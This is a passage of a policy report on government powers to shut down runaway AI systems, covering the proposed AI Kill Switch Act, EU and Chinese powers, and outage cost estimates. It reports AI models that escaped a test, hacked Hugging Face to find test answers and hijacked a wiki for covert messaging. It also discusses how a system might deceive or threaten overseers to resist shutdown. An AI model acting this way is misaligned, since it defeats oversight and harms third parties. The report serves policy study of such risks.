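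Carney granted that nobody had done anything wrong but still concluded that Canada was too dependent. A hospital that loses its AI service at 10 p.m. is in the same position whether the official responsible was hostile, mistaken or dealing with a real emergency. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe put it more harshly, saying that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Reiners' argument gives a reason to think that deliberate cut-offs will be rare, but it does not reduce the damage one would do. A mistaken official may also not consider how self-destructive the order is.

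The reply also has limits. Motive affects both the remedy and how long a cut-off lasts. Officials can correct a mistake in days or weeks, while coercion may continue until the other side gives in, and a real containment might have to last until investigators had found every copy of the system. The June shutdown is also weak evidence of how deep the dependence goes, because users lost a three-day-old model and kept its predecessors. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a dependent nation can be unplugged overnight. An American official showed in June that he could withdraw the newest model overnight, but not that France would stop working without it.

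The evidence did not fully support the fear of deliberate coercion. The concern about dependence was reasonable but largely untested, and it matters more for containing a runaway system. A host state facing a real emergency would accept heavy losses to its own companies, so the restraint Reiners relies on would be weakest in the widest shutdowns.

His solution is for Washington to guarantee its allies access to American AI. That would help against coercion and might discourage careless orders, but no responsible government could promise to leave a runaway system running because its allies were using it. Chavez argues that the United States cannot promise never to cut its allies off, but that it can set clear rules for doing so and eventually write them into law. Any law that creates a shutdown power, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would have to specify whether foreign users get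 a warning, whether hospitals abroad may keep a substitute service, and who gets access back first. In June 2026 Lutnick himself decided who would get access back first, in a list of American organisations attached to a letter.

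## National powers to order a shutdown

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is the closest any real event has come to a runaway AI system. The two companies contained the incident themselves, and neither company's account mentions a government order.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the US government order a company to shut down a runaway AI system. The European Union gained powers over AI models in August, and the British government rejected a kill switch in September. These powers differ in how far they reach abroad and in whose losses an official would have to consider.

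### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, runs a public library of AI models and datasets that developers all over the world use. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. These models had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. They weren't supposed to have internet access but found a way to get it, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release did most of this.

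According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models. OpenAI (2026) later reported that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Earlier, in the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face breaks down the harm by country, so the wiki is the clearest case of harm outside the United States.

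Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its systems and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its network three days later, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day. It halted the tests, then deactivated and encrypted the research model. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, some of its staff had seen an agent using the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the earlier signs were.

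Containing the models had hardly any side effects abroad. OpenAI's customers lost no service, because none of them depended on the research model. Containment mainly disrupted OpenAI itself. The company paused some training of models it did plan to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The models had acted outside OpenAI's control for more than a week, but the company could still halt the tests driving them, and in its summary it reported no copy of the research model running anywhere else. Stopping a popular model might have been just as easy, but customers in many countries would have lost access to it.

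Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models through their developers' commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like hacking. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. A smaller victim might not have had the computers or staff to do that. If a government withdrew the leading hosted models during an attack, defenders in every country would need a substitute at the same time.

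Foreign governments learned of the incident in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the European Commission before disclosing their incidents publicly, officials said in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during separate tests. By contrast, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, relayed what OpenAI had already published. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and those developers don't want to lose access to the EU market.

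### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

American law does not require AI companies to be able to shut down their own models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July to change that. Lieu's office said the bill was prompted by the Hugging Face break-in and by the June suspension of Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein had made a similar complaint in June, arguing that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

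The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the shutdown power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. It covers only companies that operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, offer that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The department would update the definitions every year.

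The bill would also cover foreign companies, since a Chinese or European developer with enough revenue would meet these conditions. But the department would struggle to enforce an order against a firm with no staff or property in the United States.

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
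- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last kind has no minimum level of harm. RAND's definition requires potentially catastrophic consequences, but under the bill, a model that loosened one of its own safety restrictions without permission could qualify. A broad trigger makes sense if officials want to act before anyone dies, but it also means a hospital in another country could lose a service over an incident that had not yet hurt anybody.

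In another respect the trigger is surprisingly narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points this out, and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, which may explain the poor fit. A government lawyer could argue that the models left the test when they left OpenAI's network, since the bill defines red-teaming as requiring a controlled environment. Still, it is odd that the secretary would need this argument for the incident that the sponsors cite.

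The June suspension fits no better, because the jailbreak also came to light in testing and nobody had shown that a covered incident had taken place. The bill leaves export law unchanged, so a future commerce secretary with the same worry could send the same kind of letter without the procedures the bill would introduce.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but not the State Department. Neither official could veto the order.

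An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary could tell the company to stop the model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The department would also have to write rules requiring companies to stay able to do these things. In writing the rules, it must consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling a single capability, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

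Suspending particular accounts could spare most foreign users if the company knew which accounts were causing the trouble. Being able to suspend particular accounts might also help an official cut off only foreigners, which Anthropic could not do in June. But the bill allows suspension only of accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the secretary has identified as posing a risk.

A company that broke the law's ordinary requirements could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the higher penalty would be nearly fifteen times that income. The largest developers could afford to defy an order for a while, but they would also risk a lawsuit by the attorney general.

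The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives no such right to customers or foreign governments, and an order would have no expiry date.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI moved faster in July, when it went public within a day of connecting its models with the break-in. It has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In a fast-moving case, the developer would probably have decided what to switch off before the department knew of the problem, and the bill does not require a company to consult anyone about that decision.

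### What the bill means for users abroad

As written, the bill counts foreign victims of a runaway system but not foreign victims of the shutdown. Its clause on deaths and economic damage does not specify where they must occur, so ten deaths in a Canadian hospital could justify an order. A judge might read the clause more narrowly, because American courts often presume that US laws apply only within the country. But the broader reading is plausible, because an order would go to a company in the United States about a system it runs there.

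The bill gives much less attention to the losses that an order would cause. It requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do, and the section on emergency orders does not repeat the requirement. The Homeland Security Act, which the bill would amend, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets vital to the United States. A power grid in Poland that ran on the same model would not count unless its failure also threatened Americans.

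The order must be proportionate to the incident, but this requirement doesn't cover the damage the order itself would do. Suppose a system is causing $100 million of damage in the United States, and shutting it down would cost hospitals and firms in other countries $300 million. The secretary could call a complete shutdown proportionate without considering the foreign losses. A conscientious official might consider them anyway, but the law would not require it, and no foreign user could appeal on the ground that they were ignored.

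After an order, the company must notify each operator and user, including those abroad, as far as practicable, and explain how the order might affect them. A foreign ministry that subscribed to the model would be notified like any other customer, possibly after its service had stopped. The bill requires a report to Congress but no notice to other governments, either before or after the order. It also sets no sequence for restoring access.

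The provision on backups could help foreigners most. If the rules required companies to keep an earlier version ready, customers in every country could probably use it, since a company would have little reason to build a backup for Americans only. In June, Anthropic's older models happened to serve as backups. But the department only has to consider such a requirement, and an earlier version would not help if the fault affected the whole family of models or the authorities closed the data centre.

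It is reasonable to leave foreign governments out of the decision, because an official who had to consult thirty of them could not stop anything within an hour. But the need for speed doesn't explain why there is no duty to tell them afterwards, or to include their hospitals when planning which services need a backup.

### Progress in Congress and California

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January; otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their chances may improve then, because House Democrats will take over the majority and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*), though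 this bill has a Republican sponsor.

In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a separate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut a system down in an emergency (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend emergency shutoffs for frontier models by 16 November, reviving an idea he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

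Another House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, addresses a problem Hugging Face had in July, when for several days it could not tell whose system was attacking it. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, want the government's standards institute to develop ways to track AI agents, identify who built and runs them, and revoke their access. These methods could make a shutdown more precise, because officials who know which agent is responsible have less need to switch off the systems around it.

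Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. In an interview that Giella quotes, he said that AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. In the July incident, OpenAI's models did take over someone else's computers, but OpenAI shut them down without difficulty once it understood what was happening. Better monitoring would have helped more than a legal power to order a shutdown, because the long delay came before anyone knew there was something to stop. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on those tests.

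### Cutting the power, and the limits of American authority

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that run AI systems. It does not mention network carriers, electricity companies or data centre owners, which control the more drastic measures. Colgan and colleagues conclude, for several reasons, that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a system's power fast enough.

Officials must find out which building the system is running in before they can order anyone to disconnect it. They also need a legal basis for the order, and the authors found the available powers uncertain and the responsibilities of institutions unclear. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. Even a successful order might not stop the system at once. In two recent events, data centres kept running on their own backup power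 after losing their connection to the grid.

Officials would cut the power supply only after milder measures had failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why those might fail. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the system may have taken over the tools for controlling it, or people may disagree about whether they have lost control at all. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people responsible. Colgan and colleagues therefore treat a combination of failures as something such a system would try to arrange, rather than as an unlikely coincidence.

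They accept that the government might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Their concern is a moderately dangerous system in a known building, where officials have good reason to act but not to ignore the courts. In such a case, losses abroad could also rival the harm at home.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably help little in the paper's scenario, in which a mid-sized firm loses control of an adapted frontier model. The bill would cover the firm only if it earned $500 million a year from the model, which is unlikely. The bill might cover the original developer, but that developer has no control over the adapted version. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals more generally for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

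American authority weakens further once a system is running abroad. An American company has to obey an American order even for servers it operates in other countries, so the US government can make it withdraw a hosted model from customers everywhere. But if a copy is running in a German firm's data centre in Germany, US courts have no power over the building and no American utility supplies it. The AI Kill Switch Act allows investigations outside the United States only where other applicable law permits them. Colgan and colleagues add that a shutdown is unlikely to work on any system that can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

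A host state can cause side-effects abroad more easily than it can contain a system that has already spread there. For example, the US government can cut off a German hospital's access to an American model more easily than it can stop a rogue copy running in the building next door to the hospital.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not it is European, to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and a company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web.

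The law's strictest obligations apply to models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its developer must evaluate the model, assess its risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The risks developers must address include AI acting outside human control, which covers runaway systems.

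The EU's enforcement process was not designed to stop a runaway AI system within hours. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and it may hold a formal dialogue with the provider before requesting any measure. The enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, and Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding another 38 to the AI Office. Even with those additions, the Commission would depend heavily on what developers told it. For example, the German wiki takeover happened in the spring, and a Commission spokesman would not say when OpenAI had reported it.

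Withdrawing a model from the market also has limited effect, because it ends access only for customers in the EU. The model can keep running in the United States and serving everyone else. If it were attacking European hospitals from an American data centre, withdrawal would not stop the attack. In July there would have been nothing to withdraw, because OpenAI had never offered the research model to the public. An order against an open-weight model could stop its developer from distributing it in Europe but would not remove existing copies.

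An order under Article 93 would mainly take a service away from Europeans, and the institution that decides answers in part to their governments and elected parliament. The developer would lose European revenue, but customers in India or Canada could keep using the model. An American shutdown order would cut them off too. The European power is therefore fairer in one sense, because most of the loss falls on people who have some say in the decision, but it is much less useful for containment because the model could keep running elsewhere.

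A national government in Europe could do more if the machines were on its own territory. Germany or Ireland, for example, could use its courts, police or emergency laws to shut down a data centre. That would stop the copy of the AI running there, along with anything else the data centre was hosting for customers in other countries.

### China and Britain

China's government has broad legal powers over networks and AI services on its territory. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 lets the State Council, the country's cabinet, restrict network communications in a particular region during a major threat to public security. Rules on generative AI from 2023 let regulators suspend services that break them and have foreign services blocked for the same reason. In 2025 the government added AI to the risks covered by its national emergency plan. Lawmakers wrote the law and the 2023 rules mainly to deal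 with cyberattacks, public order and illegal content. These powers are untested against a runaway system, but they would let Chinese officials start sooner than the American officials in the Brown study could.

China would struggle to shut down copies of its models running abroad. Many of its best models have open weights, so foreign users who run DeepSeek or Kimi on their own machines could keep doing so after a Chinese shutdown, though customers of hosted Chinese services would lose access at once. If one of those foreign copies went out of control, Beijing would have no more power to stop it than any other foreign government.

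Members of the House of Lords proposed a dedicated kill switch for Britain, but the government rejected the idea in September. According to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), the argument against it was that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is a reasonable point about where companies develop frontier models, but a weaker one about where the models run, since a British data centre could easily host a runaway copy of a foreign model.

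Despite the refusal, ministers can still make temporary regulations in an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These can include powers to requisition property, which might extend to a data centre. Ministers would still have to work out during the crisis which company to call and what it could switch off. ITPro reports that Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords' proposals but warned of practical obstacles. According to the same article, a kill switch solves only half the problem because British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A firm like Civo would benefit from that change, but the June suspension gave the argument some support.

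### Which states could stop a system

A government's ability to stop a runaway system depends more on where the system is running and who controls the machines than on whether the country has a kill-switch law. The four cases below assume that officials know where the system is and can reach its operator.

| Where the system is running | Who could stop it | Who would have to live with the result |
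|---|---|---|
| An American developer's own servers | The developer; the US government, through export law today or the AI Kill Switch Act if it passes | Customers and governments everywhere else |
| A shared American data centre, under another firm's control | That firm or the building's operator; American courts, slowly | The building's other customers, including foreign ones, and victims abroad if nobody acts |
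| A data centre in a third country, such as Germany or Britain | The operator; that country's authorities | The United States, even if an American company developed the model, and the building's foreign customers |
| Copies of an open-weight model in many countries | No single government | Every country with victims, until enough of the others act |

The first case matters most for side effects, because a few American companies control the most widely used frontier models. Only the US government could order such a company to withdraw its model worldwide, and it has already shown that it can do so within a day, using a law meant for something else. The EU could withdraw the model from its own market, and China could block it. Canada, India and Thailand could disconnect their own agencies and look for a substitute, but none of them could require the developer to stop the system or to keep it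 running for their hospitals.

In the third case, a system in Frankfurt is attacking American utilities. The US government might urgently want to stop it, but would have to ask the German government. German officials would decide whether to close a data center that holds other people's data, under laws that give Americans no more say than the AI Kill Switch Act would give Germans.

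## What large outages and internet shutdowns show about exposure

Many countries have already lost a digital service that someone else controlled. In July 2024 a faulty security update crashed millions of computers around the world. In October 2025 a fault in Virginia disrupted websites across Europe. In 2026 Iran cut most of its people off from the global internet for nearly three months. These events are useful evidence of who gets hurt when a shared service stops and how hard it is to put a price on the damage, though none of them was a response to a runaway AI system.

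### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The American company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that protects organisations' computers against hackers. According to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*, on 19 July 2024 the company sent out a hurried update with a memory error that made a component deep inside Windows read data from the wrong place. Affected machines crashed and kept restarting.

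Microsoft counted 8.5 million crashed computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). The real number was higher, because Microsoft counted only customers who had chosen to share their crash reports. Such a small share could do so much damage because many of Falcon's customers were large organisations that other people rely on. Computer Weekly reported that the failure took down an IT system used by more than half of GP practices in Britain.

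Parametrix, an insurance firm that monitors cloud services, predicted that the CrowdStrike outage would cause $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft. Health care companies would lose $1.94 billion and banks $1.15 billion, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*. Neowin reported that airlines had the highest average loss, at over $140 million each. The $44 million average in CRN's headline must cover only the quarter of the Fortune 500 that had disruptions, since $5.4 billion divided by $44 million is about 123 companies.

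Those figures came out within about a week, so they are predictions rather than totals from company accounts. Delta Air Lines later put its own loss at $500 million, more than three times the average for its sector, according to Fortune (2024). The evidence that the day was unusually bad is stronger. During the failure, 39% of companies that reported an interruption called it critical, compared with about 18% on a normal workday, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024).

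Parametrix's chief executive, Jonatan Hatzor, told Reuters that losses worldwide could reach $15 billion. According to SP-Edge, the supply-chain firm Interos found that the United States had 41% of the affected organisations, and that Britain, France and Spain together had nearly a third. These shares don't show how the losses were divided between countries, because Interos' *Data reveals at least 674,000 enterprise customers at risk of disruption globally* counts exposed customers, who may have lost a great deal or nothing.

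Losses also spread beyond CrowdStrike's own customers. Germany's federal cybersecurity office surveyed 331 affected organisations and found that 62% had their own computers crash and 48% were affected at least indirectly, according to Techzine's *German report offers insight into major impact of CrowdStrike outage*.

The CrowdStrike failure resembles a containment shutdown in its speed and lack of warning, but a containment shutdown could last much longer. After the CrowdStrike failure, everyone involved wanted the machines back on, and the company soon reported that over 97% of its Windows installations were online again.

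### Why China was largely spared

The CrowdStrike failure hardly affected China. Gao Feng of the research firm Gartner said that it affected only some foreign companies there, according to NBC Chicago's *Here’s why China was largely unaffected by Friday’s IT outage*. Few Chinese organisations will buy from CrowdStrike, which has been outspoken about the cyber threat from Beijing, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *One Nation Mostly Unaffected by the Crowdstrike Outage*. The BBC added that China relies less on Microsoft than other countries do, but that can't have been the main reason, because about 87% of the personal computers shipped in mainland China the year before ran Windows, according to figures in OODA Loop.

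*Tech outage leaves China unscathed, showcasing drive for self-sufficiency* (The Straits Times, 2024) cites an estimate that CrowdStrike's software was on only tens of thousands of Chinese devices. It also quotes Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company 360, who claimed that 90% of the country's computers use his antivirus software. If he is even roughly right, a similar mistake at 360 could disrupt China as CrowdStrike's disrupted other countries. Relying on a different supplier protected China from this outage, but using several suppliers would protect it better.

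Chen, Lv and Liu (2024) report in *Chinese Cybersecurity Stocks Soar After Global IT Outage* that shares in three Chinese cybersecurity firms rose by the 10% daily limit on the next trading day after the outage. The rise shows that investors expected these firms to benefit, but not whether their sales later grew. Jackson (2026) argues more broadly in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, that a country that adopts advanced AI later but copes better with disruptions could overtake one that adopted it first. He bases this on hypothetical futures rather than on outage data.

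### The Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres that it calls regions. On 19 October 2025, shortly before midnight Pacific time, its northern Virginia region lost the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to two copies of a program that automatically updates the service's list of addresses. One copy, running late, replaced the current list with an old one. The other copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted it. This left the address record empty, and the software could not repair it, so engineers had to do so manually.

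AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them. It then tried to reconnect to so many at once that it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers experimented carefully before they held back new work and restarted parts of the system. A backlog of network changes then caused more failures that lasted until the afternoon.

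The timing was worse for Europe than for Virginia, where the fault occurred. The outage began on a Monday at 2:48 a.m. in Virginia, which was 7:48 a.m. in Britain and 8:48 a.m. in Germany. Services did not fully recover until 10:20 p.m. British time, so British users had problems on and off for their whole working day.

Many people abroad lost services because the companies behind them ran on AWS. Signal stopped working, and Slack, Zoom and thousands of websites around the world had problems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. The outage also affected some customers who had chosen to run their systems in other regions. For about an hour and a half, users of the data-analysis service Redshift could not run queries with their usual AWS accounts in any region, because a defect made the software check their permissions in Virginia. Some customers in other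 regions could not sign in to the console they use to manage their servers. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours.

According to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*, Ookla's complaints site, Downdetector, received over 17 million reports about 3,500 organisations, most of them from the United States, Britain and Germany. These numbers indicate how far the failure reached but not what it cost. They also depend on where people use Downdetector, so a country with few users would hardly appear in them even if the outage badly disrupted its banks.

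Customers who kept a copy of their database in another region could keep using that copy, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. Customers have to set up a substitute like this before an outage.

Closing an American cloud region to stop an AI system could likewise affect firms in Frankfurt or Mumbai that had never chosen to depend on Virginia. AWS might not be able to list those firms in advance, since it had not caught the Redshift defect itself. Reopening the region could also take much longer than ordering it closed. Engineers could avoid some of these problems with a day's notice, but an emergency order might not allow that much time.

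### What national internet shutdowns cost

Outages end as soon as engineers can end them. Deliberate internet shutdowns are closer to containment in that respect, because a government decides to withdraw the service and decides when to restore it. They differ in who gets hurt, which is mainly that government's own population, and they remove far more than an AI service. (Shutting down the internet worldwide, a last resort that RAND researchers have examined, would go further still.)

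Uganda's government ordered an internet shutdown on 13 January 2026, two days before an election. Simon Migliano of the research site Top10VPN estimated that it cost $3.8 million a day, or $16 million over its 101 hours (quoted in Eco-Business, *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies*, 2026). Using the same tool, he put Iran's losses at $37.4 million a day during the shutdown it began that month. The Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria cites a higher total for Uganda, $22.8 million. The difference may come from the social media blocks that followed the shutdown, which Migliano estimated separately at $8.6 million.

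Iran imposed a second, much longer shutdown when the United States and Israel attacked it. It lasted from 28 February to 26 May, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026). OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) quotes the communications minister as saying that about 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on being connected.

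Estimates of the cost of internet shutdowns in Iran range from about $2 million to $80 million a day. The lowest is from Iran's communications ministry, reported in Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War*. The highest is from Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, which ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) presents alongside a calculation by the fact-checking service Factnameh. ThePrint's *Iran’s 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026) reports a total from the internet monitor NetBlocks. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* and two bne IntelliNews articles, *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026) and *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* (2026), give other industry figures.

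| Who made the estimate | Loss per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry (Financial Tribune) | $2.2 million | Lost revenue of digital businesses during the war |
| Abbas Ashtiani, ICT guild (Iran Daily) | $10 million to $15 million | Direct, indirect and opportunity losses |
| Abbas Ashtiani again (bne IntelliNews) | $30 million to $35 million | Direct losses, indirect costs and lost profit |
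| NetBlocks (ThePrint) | About $37 million | The economy, from a total of $2.6 billion over 70 days |
| Factnameh (ASL19) | About $40 million | The whole digital economy |
| Iran Blockchain Association (bne IntelliNews) | About $24 million to $55 million | The digital economy, from a range for 70 days |
| Afshin Kolahi, Chamber of Commerce (ASL19) | $30 million to $40 million, or $70 million to $80 million | Direct losses only, or direct and indirect together |

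Ashtiani appears twice because two outlets reported very different daily figures from him in the same period. Both also gave a total of about $1 billion for the seven or eight weeks so far, or roughly $20 million a day, which matches neither daily figure.

### How the calculators work

Several of the estimates cluster around $40 million, but the methods behind them share the same basic idea and would tend to agree even if that idea were wrong. Factnameh multiplies the digital economy's share of national output by output per day. For Iran that is 4% of $1,016 million, or $40.6 million. NetBlocks' COST tool, which Migliano also uses, is more elaborate, but according to Fox News it also estimates the immediate effect on GDP of taking a country's digital economy offline, using data from bodies such as the World Bank.

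Factnameh's method assumes that the whole digital economy stops and that everything else carries on. It therefore sets substitutability to zero in the formula for lost services. This overstates the loss where local services keep working, and omits losses to farms and factories that need the internet only to take orders. The method also gives a lower estimate for a new shutdown if earlier ones have shrunk the digital economy. An Iranian official said in February that the digital share of output had fallen from 4.72% to about 4%, and ASL19 suspects that repeated shutdowns are part of the reason. At the old share, the estimated daily loss would be $48 million.

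Estimates of what shutdowns cost also depend on what counts as a shutdown. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts the world total for that year at $19.7 billion. Nearly a fifth of that, $3.73 billion, comes from a Russian restriction that let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western web pages load. Top10VPN treated this restriction as an outage and calls the $3.73 billion a high-level approximation. Top10VPN stops counting social media blocks after a year, on the assumption that people have moved to other platforms by then.

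The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit organisation, uses a different method in its NetLoss calculator. Governments tend to cut the internet during unrest, which itself hurts the economy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count damage from the unrest as damage from the shutdown. To avoid this, NetLoss first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and a country's past shutdowns, and then estimates how output changes with the predicted shutdowns. This works only if elections and past shutdowns affect the economy only through new shutdowns, which is doubtful because investors often wait for an election result before spending money.

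In the Internet Society's worked example, its NetLoss calculator estimates that a ten-day total shutdown in India would cost $83 million, about 0.03% of what India produces in that time. Factnameh's method, with Iran's 4% share, would give over $11 billion for the same event. Part of the gap comes from a questionable step in NetLoss, which multiplies the result by the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional, here 35%. The estimated cost of a total blackout therefore falls if the government also blocked social media often that year. Without this step, the estimate would be $237 million, still far below $11 billion.

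Calculators of this kind cannot give a reliable total for a future AI shutdown. They are more useful for comparing countries or periods with one method, provided readers give little weight to small differences.

### What Iran's domestic network replaced

The ministry estimates that Iran's digital businesses lost $111 million in the January blackout, or about $11 million a day for nearly ten days. It puts their losses during the war at $2.2 million a day, a fifth as much.

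Officials credit Iran's domestic network with keeping banking, messaging, transport and health services running inside the country during the war, when the government mainly blocked the international gateways. Many large companies had also moved their databases to Iranian data centres after January.

The exact figures are doubtful, partly because the ministry belongs to the government that ordered the shutdown. Its wartime total, $91 million in lost revenue, covers only about 40 days. In January the minister put the damage to the digital economy at 5 trillion tomans a day, including side-effects, but the later report implies about 2 trillion for the same blackout. It is still plausible that losses fell for the reason officials give.

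The substitute did not work equally well for everyone. A bank transfer can stay inside Iran, but some businesses relied on foreign platforms. A Tehran clothing firm that sold through Instagram told Bloomberg, in the report that ThePrint carried, that it had lost 80% to 90% of its marketing channels. Millions of people moved to Iranian messaging apps, which have no end-to-end encryption, so the authorities can read their messages. The government also sold approved businesses and professionals a less restricted connection, Internet Pro, for up to $100 per SIM card. *The price of access* describes the result as a more unequal system in which the quality of people's connection depends on their means.

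Substitutes for a blocked network may also lead a government to take more harmful measures. In September Iran's deputy communications minister said that if Starlink, the satellite internet service, spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. He was talking about controlling people, but officials trying to isolate an AI system could face the same choice. A connection that keeps a hospital online during a network shutdown might also keep the AI system online, and officials might then cut the electricity, which would hurt more people.

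### Whether poorer countries lose less

Poorer countries lose less in dollars. Estimates from the same tool put the daily cost of Uganda's shutdown at a tenth of Iran's. According to Top10VPN, shutdowns in 2025 affected more than twice as many internet users in Asia as in Europe but did much less economic damage in Asia, partly because incomes are lower there. The CrowdStrike outage hit large organisations in rich countries hardest.

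But these calculations start from economic output, so they would give a small number for a poor country even if a shutdown stopped everything in it. Afghanistan shows how much such a number can leave out. On 29 September 2025 the Taliban authorities shut down the national fibre-optic network for 48 hours, which also stopped mobile calls and text messages. The UN mission there (UNAMA) interviewed 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces for its report *Out of reach* (2025).

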